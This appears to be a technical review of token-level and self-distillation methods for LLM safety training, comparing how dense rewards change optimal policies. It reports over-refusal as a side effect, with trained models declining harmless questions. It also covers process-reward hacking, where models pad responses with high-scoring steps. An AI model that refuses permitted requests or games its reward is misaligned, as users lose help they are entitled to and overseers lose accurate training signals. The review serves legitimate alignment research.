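Another test shows that training stopped short of the optimum. It compared both directions of the KL divergence and an equal mixture of the two on the smallest model. All three have the same minimum, so the results would have been the same if training had reached it, but harmful responses ranged from 11.8% to 15.4% and over-refusal from 6.4% to 10.3%.

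### Inheriting the copy's style

A copy can also pass on unintended changes in style. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, gave the copy a list of safety principles that distinguished high-risk from manageable requests. The copy's answers became shorter, less varied and more like refusals, and the trained model learned the same habits. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original Qwen3-VL-4B described the methods and why people condemn them, while the trained model began by saying it couldn't help.

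The distilled model won 64.5% of comparisons with the original model on safety but only 25.0% on helpfulness, where 50% means no difference. GRPO with an outcome reward scored 63.8% on safety and 50.7% on helpfulness. But on another test, GRPO lowered the score for complying with safe requests from 95.0 to 51.8, while the distilled model scored 96.6. The outcome reward and the copy also favored different behavior, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of giving a signal at every token.

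To address this, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the copy before distillation, using a mix of responses that followed the principles and responses that preserved its normal expressiveness. This improved both safety and helpfulness, as the theory predicts when the copy is better.

### When the copy's guidance fades

The safety-instructed copy has to continue whatever the model has already written. Once the text says "Mix bleach and ammonia in a bucket, then", even a copy instructed to refuse may finish the recipe. If it does, training on its token probabilities makes the model more likely to do the same.

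In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) had an untrained model start answering a harmful prompt and the safety-instructed copy finish the answer. The copy brought the response back to safety less often when the untrained model had written more of it. They therefore trained on only the first 128 tokens until the copy could bring at least 75% of longer responses back to safety, which happened by training step 50, and then raised the limit to 1,024 tokens.

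On Qwen3-1.7B, a fixed limit of 32 tokens gave an average safety score of 80.3%, compared with 85.1% for 512 tokens and 82.8% for 1,024. The adaptive limit gave 86.1%. These differences are modest, but they suggest that supervising more tokens doesn't always help.

Liu and colleagues also found that about 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the KL divergence between the model and its copy. Slightly more than half of the divergence in that 8% came from tokens they judged irrelevant to safety, such as punctuation, articles and task-specific words. They kept the penalty only where the two models' most likely next words suggested a change of course, such as from "The" to "But" or from "make" to "check", or where one of the words named a risk.

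With both changes, training used about 7 tokens per response instead of 654. Average safety on Qwen3-1.7B rose from 83.5% under full distillation to 91.2%, and over-refusal fell slightly, from 6.8% to 6.2%. On a 7-billion-parameter model, safety rose from 75.6% to 96.1%, but over-refusal also rose, from 5.4% to 14.6%.

The choice of tokens mattered even when their number didn't change. With about 2% of tokens selected from the first 128, the safety score was 80.4% for random selection, 85.3% for selecting the largest KL differences, and 90.0% for the word-based rule. But training only on function words also raised the original model's safety from 54.4% to 75.6%, so differences that look purely stylistic can still make a model more likely to refuse.

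Filtering the penalties also changes the optimum. Because the model no longer has to match the copy everywhere, many policies can satisfy the objective, including some that are safer than the copy. On Qwen3-1.7B, the safety gain was 137% of the gain from the instructions alone.

Updating the copy during training also changes the target. In a run with full distillation, Liu and colleagues replaced the copy every 100 steps with the newly trained model, which was also given safety instructions. Safety rose from 83.5% to 91.6%, but average reasoning performance fell from 60.5% to 55.4%.

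### Penalizing only fifty words

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) used a copy that refuses almost everything. They made it by adding a fixed "refusal" vector to the model's internal activity at every token, without giving it any instructions. This copy refused 95% to 100% of 805 harmless prompts, including "Who is Larry Page?"

The trained models refused only 1% to 4% of the same prompts, close to the original models' rates. Full imitation would have made them refuse nearly everything. SafeSteer avoids this partly by training on only 100 harmful prompts, and partly by penalizing differences on just 50 words or word pieces, which form a set S. It applies the following loss at every position in the response:

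$$\sum_{v\in S}\pi(v|x,y_{<t})\log\frac{\pi(v|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_c(v|x,y_{<t})}$$

Leaving out the rest of the vocabulary changes where the minimum falls. If the copy gives a selected word probability q and the model gives it p, the term p log(p/q) is smallest at p = q/e, or about 37% of q. The objective therefore doesn't train the model to refuse as often as the copy, and it doesn't constrain the probabilities of the other words.

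The average rate of harmful responses fell from 4.6% to 1.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 3.8% to 3.5% on Llama-3-8B. Penalizing the whole vocabulary instead lowered the average score on mathematics and programming from 44.9 to 41.1 on Llama-3.2-3B and from 59.0 to 58.6 on Qwen3-4B. This comparison supports restricting the penalty to protect other abilities, but it doesn't show which part of the method prevented over-refusal.

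### Where should a dense signal act?

Ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared safety-trained Llama-2 and Gemma models with their base versions on 330 harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two versions was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Starting the base Llama model's response with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1%. Starting a safety-trained model's response with a few harmful tokens raised the rate of harmful responses from near zero to over 50%.

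Qi and colleagues' explanation is that if a model always opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening during training, so it receives hardly any penalty for what would follow one. Denser penalties alone don't fix this, because a penalty can only act on text that appears in training. The optimal policy specifies what to do after every opening, but training provides little evidence about what to do after the rare ones.

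The signal from self-distillation is also strongest at the start of a response. Fu and colleagues found that the gap between the instructed copy and the original model peaked in the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. Words that signal compliance, such as "Sure" and "Here", were among those with the largest differences.

Li and colleagues chose SafeSteer's 50 words by letting the steered copy refuse harmless prompts and selecting the words whose probability the steering raised most consistently. With one-token responses, they found only words that open a refusal, such as "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". With seven-token responses, the list shifted towards reasons for refusing, such as "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful". This compares lists of words rather than models trained on them, but it suggests that a signal limited to the first token would teach a model little beyond how to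 start a refusal.

A dense signal should therefore also cover later points where the model can still turn away from a harmful response, so the training text has to include responses that are already partly harmful. Qi and colleagues trained models on examples that begin with harmful text and then switch to a refusal, which made the models more robust to several attacks. With OPSA, a model can learn similar corrections from its own harmful responses early in training. When attackers supplied a harmful opening, every attempt failed against the OPSA-trained versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. But OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models against an attack that repeatedly rewrites the prompt.

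Methods other than per-token penalties can also affect the later tokens of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages on preferences between whole responses. Between tokens 20 and 100, this suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO.

The copy's next-token probabilities may also be the wrong signal late in a response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity shows little recognition of harm at ordinary words, but shows it clearly if a developer inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn, and more clearly as the harmful text grows longer. A copy that continues a dangerous recipe may therefore still be able to identify it as harmful. Where token-by-token imitation stops working, a developer could use occasional checks of the whole text so far.

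## Can dense feedback speed up learning without changing the goal?

Dense feedback leaves the optimal policy unchanged if each response's total reward stays the same or shifts by a constant shared by all responses to the same prompt. Researchers have proposed several dense rewards meant to meet this condition, and adding up the rewards shows which ones do. Even when the totals match, training can produce noticeably different models, because no training run reaches the optimum exactly.

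### Dividing one score among the tokens

The most direct approach takes the reward model's score for the finished response and gives each token a share. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, base the shares on attention weights, which measure how much the reward model draws on each token when it computes its score. They rescale the weights a_1, …, a_T so that they add up to 1. If r is the final score and w is a number between 0 and 1, the rewards are

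$$r_t=w\,a_t\,r\ \text{ for } t<T,\qquad r_T=w\,a_T\,r+(1-w)\,r$$

These add up to r, so the optimal policy stays the same with or without a KL penalty.

Chan and colleagues' proof covers a slightly different version, which adds the shares to the original reward and so doubles the total to 2r. They present the shares as differences of a potential. The shaping theorem requires the potential to be a function of the prefix, but theirs depends on the finished response, and one prefix can lead to many finished responses. The best response stays the best simply because doubling every total doesn't change the ranking. With a KL penalty, however, doubling the totals has the same effect as halving β. If a developer treated only the harm penalty this way, λ would double relative to the task reward.

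Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, get the shares from attribution methods, which estimate how much each token contributed to a score. One of these methods, SHAP, hides different combinations of tokens and averages the effect of adding a given token back. In their example, the text "I like apples" has a reward of 2.1, and the three words contribute 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17. Koo and colleagues then convert these contributions into positive shares that add up to 1. Multiplying the shares by the reward gives the words about 0.45, 0.60 and 1.05, which again add up to 2.1.

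The conversion discards whether each word raised or lowered the penalty. Suppose an answer names a dangerous mixture, then warns against it, and still gets a small harm penalty. The warning is assigned part of that penalty even though it made the penalty smaller. Chan and colleagues note the same limitation for attention weights. The penalties still add up to the correct total, so the optimal policy is unaffected, but the feedback on individual words can be misleading.

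### Rewarding each change in the score

*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by having the reward model score the text after every token and rewarding each token by the change in score. This is the change rule again, so the rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. Their total doesn't depend on how well the model scores unfinished text, which it never learned to do, because an error in a prefix's score shifts one token's reward and shifts the next one's by the same amount in the opposite direction.

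The cancellation helps only if the final score was already the objective. In *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chu (2026) adds changes in a newly learned score φ to an existing reward and claims that the optimal policy stays the same. Without discounting, the added rewards sum to φ(x,y) − φ(x), which varies between responses. Chu trains φ to tell better responses from worse ones, so it acts as a second reward model, with a weight of 0.3. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, the method had a win rate of 90.8%, compared with 84.3% for ordinary GRPO. Some of that gain may come from a better objective rather than faster learning.

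### Subtracting the average

A third approach makes the added rewards cancel within each response. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) offsets every added reward with a deduction later in the episode, and proves that each valid version of this method is equivalent to potential-based shaping. With discounting, the deduction must be larger than the reward it cancels. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a reward 1,000 steps later requires a deduction about 23,000 times its size.

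Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, use γ = 1 and a simpler correction. If F_t is the step scorer's reward for step t, they subtract the average for the whole response:

$$F'_t=F_t-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}F_i$$

The corrected token rewards add up to zero, so a response's total reward equals its final reward. This removes any incentive to write extra steps that score well, but it also removes any information about harm that the final reward lacks. For example, the answer "Mix bleach and ammonia. Scrub well." has eight tokens, and the change rule gives "ammonia" a reward of −1. After subtracting the average of −1/8, "ammonia" gets −7/8 and the other seven tokens get +1/8 each, which add up to zero, the same as with no penalty. A developer who wants a safer optimal policy therefore has to include harm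 in the final reward and use the token scores only to locate it.

### Correcting only the rewards that change the ranking

Forbes and colleagues also adapt action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), which changes the added rewards only where they would alter which responses are best. It is designed for tasks where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Let U* be the highest sum of step rewards that any correct solution obtains from the current point, or zero if that sum is negative. The method raises the sum for every correct solution to U* and caps the sum for wrong solutions just below 1 + U*. All correct solutions then earn the same total reward, and wrong solutions earn less.

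This preserves the set of best responses, but not the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Suppose a correct solution has step rewards of 2 in total and a wrong one has 6. The reference policy is equally likely to write either, β is 0.5, and the cap lies 0.01 below the correct solution's total:

| Reward | Correct solution | Wrong solution | Optimal odds, correct to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 1 | 0 | 7.4 to 1 |
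| With uncorrected step rewards | 3 | 6 | 1 to 403 |
| With the average subtracted | 1 | 0 | 7.4 to 1 |
| With the action-dependent correction | 3 | 2.99 | 1.02 to 1 |

The action-dependent correction ranks the correct solution only slightly above the wrong one, so the optimal policy chooses the wrong one almost half the time. A larger margin would help, but other wrong solutions could still gain or lose probability because of their step scores.

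### A test on stored reasoning

Forbes and colleagues checked both corrections on about 84,000 reasoning traces written for 5,750 exam questions. Each step was labeled 1 if good and −1 if poor. For each question, they found the traces with the highest total reward and compared them with the traces that reached the right answer. A false positive is a wrong trace with the highest total, and a false negative is a correct trace with a lower total. Delta is the rule from Gao and colleagues that uses differences between neighboring steps.

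| Reward | False positives | False negatives | True positives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original step rewards | 3.2% | 44.8% | 7.4% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 13.5% | 0.6% | 51.6% | 34.2% |
| Average subtracted | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| Action-dependent correction | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.2% | 47.8% |

The 44.8% figure makes the original rewards look worse than they are, because a correct trace counts as a false negative even if the highest-scoring trace was also correct. The false positives are more worrying. Only 10.6% of traces had the highest total under the original rewards, and about 30% of those were wrong.

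The zeros in the last two rows follow from the algebra, because subtracting the average reduces each trace's total to its final reward, so a correct trace can't score lower than a wrong one. Forbes and colleagues analyzed stored data and trained no models, so their test shows that the uncorrected rewards create bad incentives but doesn't show that the corrected ones speed up learning.

### Credit that depends on later text

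Correct totals aren't enough for every training algorithm. For methods that take rewards back, Bahrpeyma also lists the condition that the extra reward at a step must not depend on what the agent does afterwards. Subtracting the average breaks this condition because the average includes later steps. Forbes and colleagues deliberately drop the condition, and the totals still rank complete responses correctly.

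However, PPO credits each token only with the rewards from that token onward. This is valid when earlier rewards are already fixed, but here a later choice changes them. For example, suppose the model is about to write the last step of a ten-step solution. The correct answer earns a final reward of 1 but gets a step label of −1 by mistake, while a wrong answer earns no final reward and gets a label of 1. Over the whole response, the correct answer earns 1 more than the wrong one. But the wrong answer earns 0.8 more on the last step, because that count leaves out the nine earlier steps, whose rewards it lowers by 0.2 each. PPO would therefore push the model towards the wrong answer.

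An algorithm that uses only response totals doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't benefit from the step rewards either, because they cancel in the total. Some earlier versions deduct the accumulated step rewards on the last step. This works with PPO because the deduction is already fixed when the model writes that step.

The same problem affects shares based on attention or attribution. If a developer divides a score equally among 100 tokens, the last token receives only 1% of it, even if that token decides the whole score. The KL penalty on that token stays at full strength, so late tokens get too little reward relative to the penalty. The change rule avoids this problem because each reward depends only on text the model has already written.

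### Experiments with equal totals

Chan and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison of dense and final rewards. They kept each response's total, the PPO settings and the target for the KL divergence the same, and varied only how they distributed the reward. The qualities they rewarded were positive sentiment, good summaries and helpfulness, not safety. The table gives the average reward during training, so it favors methods that learn quickly:

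| Task and model | Reward at the end | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries, GPT-J | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Helpful dialogue, OpenLLaMA 7B | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, training with attention shares reached the best average reward of training with a final reward in fewer than half as many steps. The gap on summaries was small. In the dialogue task, a judge model rated the attention-trained model's responses better in 69% of comparisons, a large difference for two objectives with the same optimum.

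Chan and colleagues also varied the length of the reviews from 20–30 tokens to 140–160. Training with a final reward became less stable as the reviews got longer, and some runs collapsed after finding a good policy. The runs that succeeded did about as well as those on shorter reviews. Giving every token an equal share of the reward also prevented the collapses, so dense feedback can help even without information about which words mattered. Better settings for the final reward might also have prevented some collapses, but the researchers didn't search for them extensively.

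Attribution gave less consistent results. SHAP shares raised the win rate against the untrained model from 48.7% to 54.0% in one of Koo and colleagues' two dialogue tasks, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.8% in the other. The best results came from mixing SHAP with another attribution method and tuning the weights over 25 short training runs. The final reward got no comparable tuning, so part of the improvement may come from the tuning itself.

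### The change rule with harm scores

Li and colleagues' experiments are more relevant to safety because they applied the change rule to a harm score. They used the benchmark from Dai and colleagues, with one model scoring helpfulness and a cost model scoring harm, and compared token-by-token rewards with final rewards from the same two models. The fixed penalty gave helpfulness and harm equal weight, while the adaptive penalty adjusted the weight on harm during training. The table shows each result with a final reward first and with token rewards second:

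| Training | Helpfulness | Harm cost | Responses rated safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, PPO, fixed penalty | 1.68 → 1.71 | 0.67 → 0.41 | 50.3% → 54.9% |
| LLaMA-7B, PPO, adaptive penalty | 1.38 → 1.55 | −0.18 → −0.28 | 67.2% → 67.3% |
| LLaMA-7B, RLOO, fixed penalty | 1.33 → 2.27 | 0.85 → 2.05 | 44.2% → 37.0% |
| LLaMA3-8B, PPO, fixed penalty | 14.87 → 14.24 | −0.45 → −0.77 | 58.2% → 65.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B, PPO, adaptive penalty | 15.36 → 16.57 | 0.03 → −0.10 | 51.6% → 57.3% |

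Token rewards made the models safer in all four PPO comparisons, though the difference was negligible in one. With a fixed penalty, the objective apart from the KL penalty was half of helpfulness minus harm cost. For LLaMA-7B with PPO, this value rose from 0.50 to 0.65, so the model trained with token rewards did better at the shared goal. For LLaMA3-8B, it fell slightly, from 7.66 to 7.50. That model became safer by giving up more helpfulness than the objective justified, so its higher safety rate isn't evidence that it got closer to the optimum.

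RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. With token rewards, it produced a more helpful but much more harmful model. If RLOO used only response totals, training with and without token rewards would give identical updates, because the totals differ only by the score of the prompt alone, which cancels in the comparison. The difference must come from how the code used the token rewards or from random variation between runs.

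The adaptive penalty also complicates the comparison, because subtracting the prompt's harm score shifts the zero point of the harm limit. If the code adjusted the penalty weight using the token totals, the two runs had different limits.

The safety ratings in the table come from the same cost model that supplied the training signal. For a more independent check, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each trained model with its starting point, counting any harmful response as a loss. Token rewards raised the win rate in four of the five comparisons, by between 0.5 and 6.5 percentage points. In the fifth, the win rate fell by one point, but the loss rate fell by eight.

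In a separate experiment on question answering, Li and colleagues tested whether the credit has to be accurate by adding random noise to the token rewards and subtracting the sum of the noise from the last one, which kept the total the same. Even with noise as large as the normal variation in the rewards, training did better than with a final reward. Attention shares did worse than a final reward on the same task. With LLaMA-7B, the average score was 3.48 for the change rule, 1.46 for the final reward and −0.43 for attention shares. Random errors that cancel out seem to do less harm than credit that is consistently misplaced.

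### The detoxification experiment

The best-known comparison of dense and final rewards for a harm is the toxicity experiment by Wu and colleagues. They trained GPT-2 large to continue prompts that often lead to toxic text. One version rewarded each sentence by how much it lowered the toxicity score of the response so far, and the other gave a single final reward of 1 minus the toxicity of the whole response. Without discounting, the total rewards under the two methods differ only by a constant for each prompt.

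The paper doesn't state its value of γ, but Lambert notes that RLHF for language models uses γ = 1 in practice. The results still differed considerably. Toxicity here is the highest score among four responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts, and lower perplexity means more fluent text:

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Final reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
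| Sentence rewards | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The sentence rewards cut toxicity by 58%, compared with 32% for the final reward, and barely affected fluency. Toxicity also fell faster during training. Wu and colleagues suggest that the sentence rewards show the model where the toxic content is.

However, the two runs had different optimal policies. According to the paper's appendix, β was 0.3 with the final reward and 0.1 with the sentence rewards. If one response is 0.5 more toxic than another, the penalty divides the more toxic response's odds under the optimal policy by about 5 when β is 0.3, and by about 150 when β is 0.1. The optimal policy for the run with sentence rewards would therefore produce much less toxic text.

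Wu and colleagues chose these settings by searching the same set of options for both rewards and picking combinations with similar perplexity. In that search, a stronger KL penalty gave lower perplexity and higher toxicity. The weaker penalty used with sentence rewards could therefore explain some of the drop in toxicity. It should also have made the text less fluent, but the text was more fluent. The sentence rewards apparently let the model learn with a weaker KL penalty without drifting into odd text. This supports the idea that sentence rewards made optimization easier, but we can't tell how much of the difference in toxicity came from density alone.

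The 48-token limit on responses further reduces the effect density could have. A single-sentence response got its entire reward at the end under either method. Perspective also supplied both the rewards and the final toxicity scores, so some of the improvement may come from text whose toxicity Perspective underestimates. An experiment that isolates density would use longer responses, the same β for both rewards, and a toxicity measure other than Perspective.

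### Why equal goals can produce different models

When the reward comes only at the end, the algorithm has to estimate which tokens affected it. Suppose a response has 20 sentences and each changes the harm score by a random amount with the same variance. With a final reward, the credit for every sentence includes the noise from all 20. Under the change rule, the credit for a sentence includes only the noise from that sentence and later ones, an average of 10.5 sentences. The average variance falls by almost half, so training needs fewer samples for an equally reliable update.

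PPO can achieve the same reduction with its value network, which predicts the reward still to come. If its predictions were perfect, both reward schemes would give every token the same advantage, because the network would already account for the harm in the earlier text. Dense rewards help because real value networks are imperfect, especially early in training. Wiewiora proved a closely related result in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. For algorithms that learn the value of each action, adding a potential-based reward produces the same updates as starting with different value estimates. Shaping therefore gives the learner a head start, and the benefit fades as the estimates become accurate.

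Chan et al. and Koo et al. both found that dense rewards greatly reduced the value network's prediction error. Some of this reduction would occur even without better learning, because the network has less reward left to predict near the end of a response once earlier tokens have received their shares. The lower error is consistent with better learning but doesn't prove it.

PPO also has a setting that controls how much credit from a later reward passes directly back to earlier tokens, with the value network supplying the rest. Wu and colleagues used 0.99 for the final reward and 0.95 for the sentence rewards. Over 47 tokens, 62% of the credit passes back directly at 0.99, but only 9% at 0.95. With the lower setting, a final reward would affect the first tokens almost entirely through the value network. Sentence rewards depend less on the value network because they arrive closer to the words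 they score.

Normalization can also produce different results for rewards with equal totals. Many algorithms subtract an average from the rewards or divide them by their spread. A constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt cancels if the algorithm compares only those responses, but not if it averages over a batch of different prompts. Rescaling the reward without rescaling the KL penalty has the same effect as changing β.

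Dense rewards can also slow learning. The change rule penalizes "ammonia" immediately and offsets the penalty only if the text later warns the user. Until the value network learns to predict that offset, training may discourage the model from naming the danger at all. A final reward would score only the complete warning.

An agent that never finds rewards gains little from a guarantee that the optimal policy is unchanged. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game where rewards are so rare that agents need a bonus for exploring. Three earlier methods turned the bonus into a form that preserves the optimal policy, but none did better than the unmodified bonus, which can change that policy. The paper's action-dependent method also preserves the optimal policy, and it did outperform the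 unmodified bonus.

Finally, a comparison can depend on when training stops. Wu and colleagues kept the version of each model with the lowest toxicity on a validation set. If two methods approach the same optimum at different speeds, a fixed training budget makes the faster one appear to have a better goal. Training both until they stop improving would help separate speed from a difference in goals, though one could still get stuck at a worse policy.

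### Token-level safety rewards in 2026

Recent experiments with token-level safety rewards mostly change the goal along with the density. Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, trained models to write programs with fewer security vulnerabilities. After the model writes a program, a teacher model marks the tokens that belong to secure coding patterns, and each marked token earns a fixed bonus α. If the teacher finds vulnerabilities, a negative reward G, based on their number and severity, is divided equally among the program's L tokens. With n marked tokens, the added rewards come to

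$$\alpha n+L\cdot\frac{G}{L}=\alpha n+G$$

The total penalty does not depend on the program's length, but the bonus grows with the number of marked tokens. If α were 0.1 and G were −2, 20 extra secure-looking tokens would offset the penalty for the vulnerabilities. The optimal policy can therefore favor programs with unnecessary security checks, or programs that combine many checks with a real flaw.

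The trained models nevertheless wrote safer code. Quan and colleagues removed parts of the training process for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and tested the results on three benchmarks. The first counts programs that are both correct and secure, and the other two count secure programs:

| Training | CWEval | CodeLMSec | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 75.9% | 61.9% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 32.7% | 85.9% | 68.8% |
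| Fine-tuning, then PPO without token rewards | 30.8% | 83.9% | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO with token rewards | 38.5% | 88.7% | 74.8% |

PPO without the token rewards did slightly worse than fine-tuning alone, while PPO with them improved all three scores. General coding ability didn't decline. But Quan and colleagues describe ordinary PPO as lacking an explicit safety objective, so the token rewards added the teacher's security judgements as well as making the feedback denser. A test of density alone would give ordinary PPO the sum αn + G at the end of each program.

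*Robust Critics* (2026), which trains models to resist attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, compares ways of turning a harm detector's reward r into token rewards, not all of which give the same total. Giving every token r produces a total of r times the length, whereas dividing r equally among the tokens keeps the total at r. Another method gives the last token r and multiplies the reward by a decay factor for each step back. With a factor of 0.99, the total still depends on length, at about 63r for 100 tokens and 99r for 500. *Robust Critics* favors rewarding each token for its marginal contribution, on the grounds that some words affect meaning more than others. If a developer measures that contribution as the change in the detector's score, the total no longer depends directly on length.

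Token scores can also change the goal in preference training, which has no separate reward to distribute. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) modifies DPO by giving less weight to high-risk tokens in rejected responses. Ordinary DPO compares responses by the sum of their token log-ratios, which equals the log-ratio for the whole response and connects DPO to the formula for the optimal policy. With unequal token weights, the sum no longer equals that log-ratio, so the method generally favors a different policy from DPO's even if both train on the same preferences.
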